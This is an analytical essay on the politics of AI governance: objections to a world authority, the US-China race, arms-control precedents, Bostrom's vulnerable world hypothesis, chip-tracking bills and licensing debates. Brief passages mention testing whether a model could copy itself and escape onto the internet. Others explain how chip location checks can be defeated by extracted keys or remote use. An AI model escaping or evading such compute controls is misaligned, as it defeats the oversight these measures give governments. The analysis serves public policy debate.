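Thiel grants that the technologies are dangerous. But he thinks that a society without growth becomes crueller and more autocratic, because people fight over a fixed amount of wealth. He also thinks AI might go wrong even under a world state. He says people should worry about both dangers, but far more about the world state, because "no one's worried about it". That is a good reason to give the danger more thought, but it doesn't show that a world state is likelier or worse than extinction.

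Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* reports that Thiel named Yudkowsky and Bostrom among "the legionnaires of the Antichrist", who he said argue for world government to stop science. Yudkowsky wants a treaty between governments, and MIRI's draft treaty, published soon after the lectures, would leave national governments and their armies in place. Still, a council led by two great powers would decide what researchers everywhere may study and would act against countries that never agreed to its rules, which could alarm people who don't believe in the Antichrist too.

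Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more likely than a world authority to end in tyranny. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, they expect perhaps one to ten people to control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. Thiel bases his objection on Lord Acton's warning that absolute power corrupts absolutely, which applies to those few people too. A libertarian therefore has to compare the concentration of power in a company with that in a world authority.

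That comparison depends heavily on how much computing power dangerous AI needs. As long as building it takes thousands of specialised chips, inspectors can watch data centres and ignore laptops. If algorithms improve until a home computer is enough, only something like Thiel's keystroke monitoring could enforce a ban. Scher and colleagues agree that monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable and may be impossible, which is one reason they want to restrict research now. They would limit what those thousands or tens of thousands of specialists may work on, to avoid having to watch everyone. A libertarian can object to that too, but it is much less intrusive than the monitoring Thiel describes.

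Thiel is a libertarian, but his wish to keep America strong enough to resist a world state is close to the security-state commitment. He sees the United States as the most likely centre of both a world state and resistance to it. Reason reports that he spoke favourably of an anti-communism in which "you could do some pretty bad stuff" and praised the CIA of the later Cold War.

### The race with China

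Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that a country with superintelligence could quickly gain an overwhelming military advantage, so that a rival only months behind might never recover. He thought both governments would recognize the danger and the military advantage at about the same time. Each would then be tempted to break out of an agreement and would fear that the other was about to, so a safety treaty seemed fanciful to him. He wanted the United States and its allies to secure a clear lead first, then offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits.

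"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) rejected both a halt and Aschenbrenner's plan. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt and with Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that China would not tolerate an American project built to dominate it, and might sabotage or attack the project. They also expected a moratorium to fail, because armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that are supposed to trigger the halt. Without a way to verify compliance, each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own.

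Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed deterrence instead, under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that tried to seize control through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project, by cyberattack or if necessary by striking its data centres. This works only if governments discover a rival's project in time to stop it, and a government with intelligence that good could also detect many breaches of a treaty. Unlike a treaty, deterrence does not need the rival's agreement. But a state can act on suspicion alone, which makes a mistaken attack more likely.

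The US government rejects a world authority more bluntly. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The United States was the only country to push back in that week's UN debates, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Kratsios repeated the rejection at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He argued, as a libertarian might, that AI can't bring a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

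Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that his government would not allow anything to "control and stifle" AI. Reporters heard a key word differently. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) quotes him opposing "robust regulation", but CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026) quotes him vowing to block "globalist regulation". Blocking "robust regulation" would rule out strong domestic law as well as a world authority, while blocking "globalist regulation" would rule out only the authority.

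### Values and forecasts

Each of these objections combines a claim about what matters with a prediction about what would happen.

| Who | What matters | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Thiel | A state that nobody can leave is a catastrophe comparable to the destruction of the world | Fear will produce such a state, and nobody will be able to undo it |
| Aschenbrenner | Democracies, not dictatorships, should control superintelligence | A rival would break the agreement, and a lead of months could be decisive |
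| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | No single state should gain the power to dominate the rest | A halt without verification and the threat of force would collapse |
| Kratsios | Nations should govern AI for themselves | Central control would hold back AI's benefits |

Someone could share all four values and still support an authority, if the predictions are wrong. The predictions also conflict, because a body that can't stop China from cheating is not an inescapable world state. But they can be combined into one objection, that an authority might constrain the free societies that submit to its inspectors while a dictatorship builds superintelligence in secret. This objection is stronger than either prediction alone, and governments' experience with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons provides some evidence about it.

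### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the UN that an international authority own or control the world's uranium mines and all plants capable of making bomb material. No member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of countries that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

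The Soviet Union wanted the reverse order, in which countries would ban and destroy the bombs before agreeing on controls. It also refused to give up its veto. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific while the talks continued, and Stalin's bomb project was already under way. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect against Soviet opposition.

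The failure supports the strategists' view that hostile powers will not readily submit to a common authority. But the Soviet Union declined to sign, so the failure doesn't show that it would have cheated on an agreement. The United States insisted on disarming last, but this did not preserve its lead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to catch up, but it tested a bomb in August 1949, three years after Baruch's speech. A more generous offer might also have failed, since Stalin may have rejected any terms.

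The episode is also evidence against Thiel's prediction. The Hoover interview included a 1946 film about the atomic bomb, with the slogan "one world or none". If fear of Armageddon readily produced a world state, it would probably have produced one then, when leading scientists were campaigning for world government, Hiroshima had recently been destroyed, and only one country had the weapon. The obstacle was the rivalry between the two strongest countries. Thiel could fairly answer that an authority run jointly by the United States and China would remove that obstacle.

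### Arms control between enemies

Hostile states did reach agreements later, and how well they worked depended largely on inspection. Under a treaty signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each posted inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. The Soviet Union also signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and secretly expanded a germ-weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. American satellites found a forbidden radar station that the Soviet Union had built in Siberia, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and agreed to tear the station down.

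Strategists are right that a rival will cheat if it can avoid detection. That makes verification essential, and MIRI's draft agreement devotes more space to it than to anything else. The large buildings full of chips needed for training runs are easier to find than a laboratory growing bacteria. Algorithms are much easier to hide, so the ban on research would probably be the weakest part of the agreement.

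Arms-control treaties have also been easy to leave. North Korea quit the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and from the 1987 missile treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of violating the latter. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. No arms inspectorate grew into a government. This history gives little support to the fear that a world authority over AI could never be undone, though those inspectorates didn't have AI to help them watch people.

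Aschenbrenner's best reply is that missiles are a poor comparison for AI. The superpowers could safely cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, and a few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance. But a country that secretly built superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over every other country, in which case even a small chance of undetected cheating could destroy an agreement.

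But this reply assumes that the cheater could control what it built. If superintelligence is likely to kill its makers too, a cheater has much less to gain, as in the game that Grace described, where neither side gains by building so long as the other holds back. A treaty would therefore have the best chance if both governments believed what MIRI's leaders believe about the control problem. Each would also have to think the other was afraid, though they wouldn't need to trust each other. Convincing them may be harder than designing the inspections, and the draft mostly assumes that leaders will be convinced once they understand the risk.

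Aschenbrenner considered a treaty before rejecting it, but he held it to a stricter standard than his own plan. He asked whether a treaty would hold if its signatories were tempted to cheat. His plan requires American laboratories to keep their secrets from Chinese spies and engineers to solve the control problem during a short lead, but he presented both as difficult tasks worth attempting. Kratsios's statement comes closer to showing an ideological filter, since he rejected every form of central control in advance. That evidence is limited, however, because a government's speech at the UN may leave out analysis that officials did in private.

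### What the public prefers

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether ordinary people share these objections. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

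Across all seven countries, putting safety first made a proposal 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than putting innovation first. Making the rules international rather than national had only about a quarter as large an effect, which was clearest for military AI, where other countries' choices matter most. Respondents in five countries favoured international rules, but support was weakest in the two countries whose governments would have to lead a world authority. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference.

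Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that governments' approaches don't match what citizens want. That is a fair description of the United States on safety. On international rules, the Chinese government's position differs from the seven-country average but matches the view of its own public.

People who favoured international cooperation even with some loss of national sovereignty were, as expected, keener on international rules. Whether respondents placed themselves on the left or the right made no difference to their choices, which suggests that the public hasn't divided over the question along party lines. But a left-right scale may put a libertarian and a security hawk in the same place, so it can't show whether either commitment affects opinion. The survey also asked about "international" regulation in general, and someone who supports that might feel differently about foreign inspectors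 in their country's data centres.

### The UN panel and the US-China talks

The UN's scientific panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said science cannot guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel also warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. A few days later, governments, companies and campaigners met in Geneva for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to discuss how to regulate a technology that changes faster than its rules, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). New co-chairs are now preparing a second Dialogue, and the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global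 Dialogue on AI* (2026) recommends using the panel's findings to guide it.

Meanwhile, the United States and China held their first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes matching announcements from both, except that the American text says "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that both leaders rejected calls from within the US technology industry to slow down.

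US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech before the November meeting in Shenzhen that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in major military decisions involving AI. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI must remain under human control.

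These steps resemble the transparency measures that MIRI's draft would start with, but neither government presents them as leading to a halt. In the same interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. That week his government also tightened China's access to advanced chips in other countries' data centres. So the security-state commitment has not prevented an agreement with China, but it has so far limited the two countries to measures that slow neither of them down. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

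## When does monitoring count as safety, and when as surveillance?

The idea that safety might require watching everyone comes mainly from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which Thiel cites when he warns of a one-world state. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

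Bostrom's main example is a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. But physicists learned this only by investigating, and he thinks humanity was lucky that it turned out this way.

His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present state of the world. It has three features:

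- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even in ways that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

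He considers four ways to stabilise such a world: restricting technological development, narrowing the range of human motives, policing effectively enough to prevent nearly every attempt at mass destruction, and establishing strong global governance.

Bostrom expects little from restricting technology in general, because stopping all invention would itself be an existential catastrophe, though he favours holding back especially dangerous research. He also expects little from changing people's motives. Suppose a new weapon would devastate civilisation if enough malicious people used it, and the number needed could be anything from one to ten thousand, with each tenfold range equally likely. If ten thousand such people exist, halving their number prevents disaster only when the weapon needs more than five thousand users, which happens about 7.5% of the time. Bostrom's own rough estimate is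 5 or 10%.

That leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom illustrates extreme policing with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears around the neck a device with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone. Bostrom calculates that at about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of global output.

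His case for such a system is that punishment can't deter people who don't care what happens to them, so the police would have to intercept them before they act. The police might have only days or hours after someone publishes a dangerous discovery, but building the system would take years, so governments could build it in advance and leave it mostly unused. But he also says that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let a majority impose its views on everyone else and make people afraid to say anything unusual. A system on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism". Designers could reduce that danger by requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone uses the system, but he leaves open how well this would work.

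### Does Bostrom recommend surveillance?

Readers disagree about whether Bostrom recommends mass surveillance. In his summary of policy implications, he writes that a general ability to deal with inventions like easy nuclear bombs "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Some critics read this as a recommendation. Defenders answer that it applies only if such inventions exist, which he calls an open question. He also says that this reason for surveillance is strong roughly in proportion to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and that he offers no judgement on the overall balance of arguments.

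The defenders are right about the argument, but the misreading is understandable, because Bostrom describes the Panopticon in detail and says relatively little about its dangers, which he considers already well known. He did list a remedy that both libertarians and progressives would rather leave out, and he analysed part of it. Anyone who rejects that remedy without considering it is applying an ideological filter, although doing so may be wise.

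Critics of the hypothesis share Thiel's fear that a state with these powers would itself be a catastrophic risk. Bostrom explains how such a government could prevent disasters, but its officials might have no reason to do so, and might even develop the forbidden weapons themselves to stay in power. Defenders reply that unusually strong surveillance could be temporary and cover only certain activities. Bostrom adds that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in panic. That is plausible, but temporary powers of this kind would be unusually hard to take back.

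Critics also object that hardly anyone wants mass destruction. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean over 8,000 people today. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that totalitarianism increases this number. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. If he is right, a surveillance state could create some of the people it is supposed to catch. But a novel is weak evidence, and on Bostrom's assumptions doubling the residual would add only about as much risk as halving it removes, so repression would have to multiply the number many times over to change the risk much.

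A third objection is that other measures exist. Vaccines and protective equipment could stop an engineered disease without anyone watching laboratories or homes. Ćirković also proposes mapping possible technologies in advance to identify the dangerous ones. Defenders answer that a black ball is by definition an invention that devastates civilisation by default, so one that vaccines can handle isn't a black ball. This protects the argument, but the argument then depends on whether black balls exist.

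Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls the rough opposite of Bostrom's view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain abilities that make civilisation's end nearly inevitable, even under present conditions. Nielsen implicitly believed this for most of his life but now has doubts. He points out that whether the hypothesis is true doesn't depend on the laws of physics alone. For example, whether a new pathogen causes a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems respond to it. Better defences could therefore make the world less vulnerable.

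### How compute monitoring works

Bostrom's argument for watching everyone applies when the ingredients of a disaster are easy to get, like the glass and batteries in his hypothetical bomb. When they are scarce, like plutonium, governments can watch the ingredients instead. Bostrom calls this a great way to reduce some threats, and suggests that anyone trying to make the world safer might start by tracking materials and equipment in the riskiest fields. AI is for now closer to the second case, because training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips.

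The simplest form of compute monitoring is an inventory. The manufacturer gives each chip an identifier and records the buyer, the buyer reports where it will install the chip, and someone later checks that the chip is still there. The check can be a visit by an inspector or a message to the chip.

A location check by message, or ping, uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. If a server in Singapore gets the answer within four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, so it isn't in China. A slow answer proves much less, since the chip may have moved or the network may be busy. A switched-off or disconnected chip sends no answer, and a thief who extracted the secret key could make another device answer in the chip's place.

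Even a perfect location check shows only where a chip is, not what it is computing or for whom, so a chip could pass while a developer in another country uses it remotely. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the banking committee, complained that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

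An inventory of chips puts an upper limit on the size of a training run. An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a long training run might achieve 40% of that. A thousand H100s would therefore take about a month to perform 10²⁴ operations, the upper limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The draft would let anyone keep roughly 16 H100s unmonitored. Those would take about five years to reach the upper limit, but less than three weeks to pass the draft's lower limit of 10²² operations. Counting chips can therefore enforce the upper limit fairly well, but not the lower one.

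Inspectors need more than a ping to learn what the chips are doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check whether the snapshots from a sample of chips matched the records. This would give inspectors far more information than a ping, but it would also be much more intrusive.

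Part of this technology is already on sale. Nvidia, which makes most advanced AI chips, offers a service called Fleet Intelligence. Software on a customer's machines streams measurements to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia describes the service mainly as a tool for keeping equipment efficient and reliable. The service also estimates the equipment's location from network and configuration data instead of satellite positioning, according to Location Business News' *Nvidia Introduces Opt-In Software to Track and Manage AI GPU Fleets*.

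### Watching chips and watching people

A chip inventory records the location of AI chips, which sit in data centres and mostly belong to companies. Unlike the Panopticon, it doesn't reveal where people go, whom they meet or what they write. An agency that inspects a few thousand buildings would also need far fewer staff and much less power than one that watches eight billion people. Tracking the chips may even reduce the need to watch people, just as controls on plutonium mean that the police don't have to search every home for a nuclear bomb.

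But compute monitoring can come closer to watching people. If cloud companies have to report who rents their chips, the government gets a list of people and what they pay for. If inspectors examine training runs, they may see a company's trade secrets or a researcher's unpublished work. MIRI's draft also includes interviews with researchers, which is surveillance in the ordinary sense, though of a small group. And if better algorithms force inspectors to lower their limits, the rules could eventually reach ordinary users.

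### Three purposes for one technique

Governments could track chips to stop a rival from getting them, to verify a treaty, or to oversee developers at home. These purposes require different amounts of information.

| Purpose | Which chips | What the checker must learn | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | American chips abroad | Whether they have gone to a forbidden country | The exporter and the US Commerce Department |
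| Treaty verification | All large stocks in the member countries | Where they are, how large the training runs are and perhaps what they contain | International inspectors, including a rival's |
| Domestic oversight | Large data centres at home | Who is training which models, and how large the runs are | A national regulator |

Export control has by far the most political support in the United States. In May 2025 Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, introduced the Chip Security Act. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, were among the sponsors of a matching House bill (Transformer, *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. By July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's annual defence bill would probably include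 it, along with two other measures to keep AI chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Negotiators expect to release the defence bill's final text this month.

The House committee's version covers only chips that companies export or transfer abroad. In the LessWrong post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) notes that this version would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including audits and pings, and give the department up to a year to require one. Rehman thinks this is too weak. The text calls for "periodic" audits, so a smuggler who knew when the auditors were coming could move chips beforehand, whereas nuclear inspectors can arrive at short notice.

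### Support that follows the purpose

At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that she wanted to rein in unlimited AI development. But she added that, whatever people thought of AI regulation in general, she had not met a single American who wanted China's military to use American AI against the United States. Scott, who described AI as a race the country must win, was just as insistent about stopping the flow of chips. Both supported the controls because they shared this concern about China. The conservative Heritage Foundation also published Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026), which argues for the bill and recommends checks based on signal delay.

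Republicans treated domestic monitoring differently. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order as a hindrance to innovation, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Some Republican senators then proposed a rule that would let the government locate American chips abroad.

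Support seems to depend on the purpose of the monitoring, but the evidence is mixed. Biden's order also covered civil rights, immigration, consumer protection and much else, so its repeal was not a judgment on the reporting rule alone. Someone can also consistently believe that a government may put conditions on exports of strategic goods but should not make its own citizens report their computing.

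Safety organisations also change their arguments to suit the purpose. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the organisation Dan Hendrycks directs, has backed tracking both abroad and at home. It supports the bill, and it was a sponsor of California's SB 1047, which would have made operators of large clusters identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a very capable model. But in *The Chip Security Act*, the fund argues for the bill largely on national advantage, saying that location checks would let companies export more chips with less risk of smuggling and that American AI would remain dominant. Someone worried about an AI race might see more exports as a drawback. The fund may sincerely value both aims, or may have chosen the argument most likely to persuade Congress.

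Nvidia's position on chip smuggling has changed with its interests. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling its chips to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of AI chips there, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang said at the December hearing he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. Denying a problem when its remedy would hurt your sales resembles solution aversion, though Huang may have changed his mind because the evidence improved.

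The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says that Nvidia representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so this claim rests on Foster's word. Both statements could be true if Nvidia can track its chips but smaller manufacturers can't.

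But Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster. Fleet Intelligence was voluntary when it came out, which Tom's Hardware thought might limit its use against smugglers. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026, two days before Huang testified, Nvidia said it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use the service so that the Commerce Department could audit the identity and location of their chips. Huang accepted in his statement to the committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that no company could stop smuggling alone. Fleet Intelligence gathers much more than a ping would, including data on power use and temperature. Nvidia evidently does not object in principle to tracking its customers' chips, at least with software it controls.

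### Support that follows the design

Some objections apply to tracking whatever its purpose. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, which opposes the bill, fears that a required security mechanism would give hackers a new way to break in, and doubts that location checks would work at scale. It compares the mechanism to the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration promoted in 1993 for encrypting phone calls. The government would have held copies of the keys, and civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union campaigned against the chip. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in it, and only one commercial phone ever used it.

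The comparison with the Clipper chip is only partly fair. Clipper was designed to let officials listen to conversations, while a ping carries no information about what a chip is computing. But any extra software with access to a chip could contain a flaw, whatever the software is for. Someone who accepts that risk to catch Chinese smugglers but rejects it in a treaty is judging the software by its purpose rather than its design.

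The bill's supporters have answered the worst of these fears by limiting what it can require. Nvidia had demanded "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the bill does not require any mechanism that hinders how a chip works, such as a kill switch, and that pings protect privacy. These limits make the bill easier for a libertarian to accept but less useful for a treaty or for domestic oversight. Regulators could learn where a chip is, but they could not tell whether it is training a forbidden model or stop the training.

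A libertarian can therefore consistently support export checks and oppose a treaty, because a treaty would require closer inspection of American companies and might let foreign officials take part. A progressive who worries about corporate power might reasonably prefer domestic oversight, since export checks don't restrain American developers. MIRI's leaders have reason to want all three. Export control alone would leave American companies free to build superintelligence.

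The same mechanism can also look different depending on who is being monitored. In July 2025, after American politicians had called for tracking chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether a chip it sold in China had a "backdoor". Some American analysts hope that mechanisms built for export control could later verify an international agreement. In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security suggested using security features on chips for both purposes. The same technology might work for both, but Chinese officials would have good reason to distrust a system that Congress had mandated to keep chips out of China. Before relying on it for a treaty, both governments would probably have to examine the hardware and software themselves and agree on who could see the results.

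## Why was licensing attacked from the left and the right?

Compute monitoring can show a government who is training a large model, but it doesn't let the government stop them. Licensing does, because the developer has to justify the model and wait for approval. A blocking power is milder, because the developer may go ahead unless an official intervenes. People often call both licensing, but an understaffed office would delay every model under a licence and let every model through under a blocking power.

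### What the 2023 proposals asked for

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and having outside experts check the results. At the same hearing, IBM's representative opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

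Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and more than twenty co-authors made the fullest proposal in July, in "Frontier AI Regulation". They wanted rules for models that might have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Nobody can measure those abilities before training, so they suggested using the amount of computation as a proxy, for example 10²⁶ operations. Developers would assess the risks, let outsiders test the model, use the results to decide whether and how to release it, and monitor it afterwards. Licensing was one way to enforce this. The paper also discussed voluntary certification and a regulator that could punish violations.

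In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework under which an independent body would license companies that develop general-purpose models like GPT-4, or models for risky uses such as face recognition. Licensed companies would have to test models before release and report incidents, and the body could audit the companies.

Altman and the senators did not say what would happen if a license were refused. Presumably the developer could change the model and apply again, release it to fewer people, or go to court. A court case would be awkward because the evidence might include working instructions for an attack.

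### Permission and discovery

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, defends what he calls permissionless innovation, the principle that people may try new things unless someone shows why they should be stopped. He argues that nobody can tell in advance which experiments will turn out well, so a society learns by letting many people try and by correcting failures through competition, lawsuits and ordinary law. An official who must approve each experiment beforehand also has more reason to refuse than to approve, because the public will blame her for approving a harmful product but will never hear of the useful ones she rejected.

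American drug regulation offers evidence for both sides. Until 1962 a company could sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration objected within a fixed period. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the agency, used this power to object to keep thalidomide off the market while the drug was causing severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. Congress responded by requiring the agency to approve each new drug and companies to prove that it works. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs then fell by more than half, with little sign that the remaining ones were better. The earlier, weaker power had been enough to block thalidomide, though economists still argue about how much of the later fall in new drugs the stricter rule caused.

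Trial and error works only if people survive the errors, so a libertarian who accepts that AI might cause human extinction can't expect lawsuits to correct that error.

The licence that Anderljung and his co-authors discussed would also have affected few experimenters. Performing 10²⁶ operations would take about 100,000 H100 chips a month, and that is far more computing power than a typical start-up has. But if algorithms improve as fast as MIRI's researchers estimate, in a little over four years a thousand chips would be enough to train a model with the same abilities in a month. A regulator who wanted to keep control of those abilities would then have to license many more developers. Libertarians therefore have good reason to fear that a narrow licensing requirement would expand.

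### Who would write the rules

Progressives and competition scholars expected the largest companies to write the rules. Altman asked for licences when OpenAI was ahead, and Anderljung's co-authors included employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If the required tests cost ten million dollars, a giant company could easily pay for them, but a small rival might give up. Regulators also need experts, and most people who understand the largest models work for the companies that build them.

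Earlier versions of this objection came from both the left and the right. Gabriel Kolko, a New Left historian, argued in 1963 that big business had sought and shaped much of the federal regulation of the early twentieth century. George Stigler, a free-market economist, argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in June 2023 that licensing would not work because, as training gets cheaper and methods spread, people who never apply for a licence will have models as capable as the licensed ones. They also argued that if only a few companies held licences, thousands of products would depend on the same models and share their flaws. They preferred to strengthen defences against misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor considered licensing before rejecting it, asking whether it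 would achieve its aim and comparing it with an alternative. Their argument is less convincing against a licence meant only to delay the spread of capable models, since a year's delay could let defenders repair software before attackers get the same tools.

The companies' later conduct doesn't fit the simplest version of the capture theory, because a company that expected licences to shut out its rivals would probably have kept asking for them. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. It would make evaluation before release mandatory, but the evaluator could not block a release and a deadline would limit any delay (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

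Someone who believes in regulatory capture could argue, perhaps correctly, that the blueprint is itself an attempt at capture, because the company expects to be inspected and has proposed an inspection it can't fail. But if supporting a rule and opposing one both count as proof of capture, nothing could count against the theory. It is more useful to ask what a given rule would let the regulator do.

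### Delay

Altman and the security strategists made the same objection in 2025, that waiting for approval gives China time to catch up. A 30-day review would use up a sixth of the six-month American lead that MIRI's researchers estimate, if all work stopped during the review. Work normally wouldn't stop, because a developer can train its next model while officials test the last one, and the armed forces can use a model before the public does. The objection is therefore much stronger against a licence to train than against a licence to release.

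### Toner on dynamism and stasis

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, observed the 2023 campaign for licensing firsthand. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Toner (2025) recalls that policy people concerned with existential risk treated licensing as their standard recommendation for months, although "Frontier AI Regulation" had offered it as one option among several. In August 2023 she co-organised two workshops on how a licensing system could work. The organisers concluded that such a system was not feasible, at least at that time.

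A community with many libertarians took up licensing, a remedy that libertarians especially dislike, and at least some of its members gave it up after studying it. That is nearly the opposite of screening out solutions for libertarian reasons. If anything, the community accepted licensing too readily.

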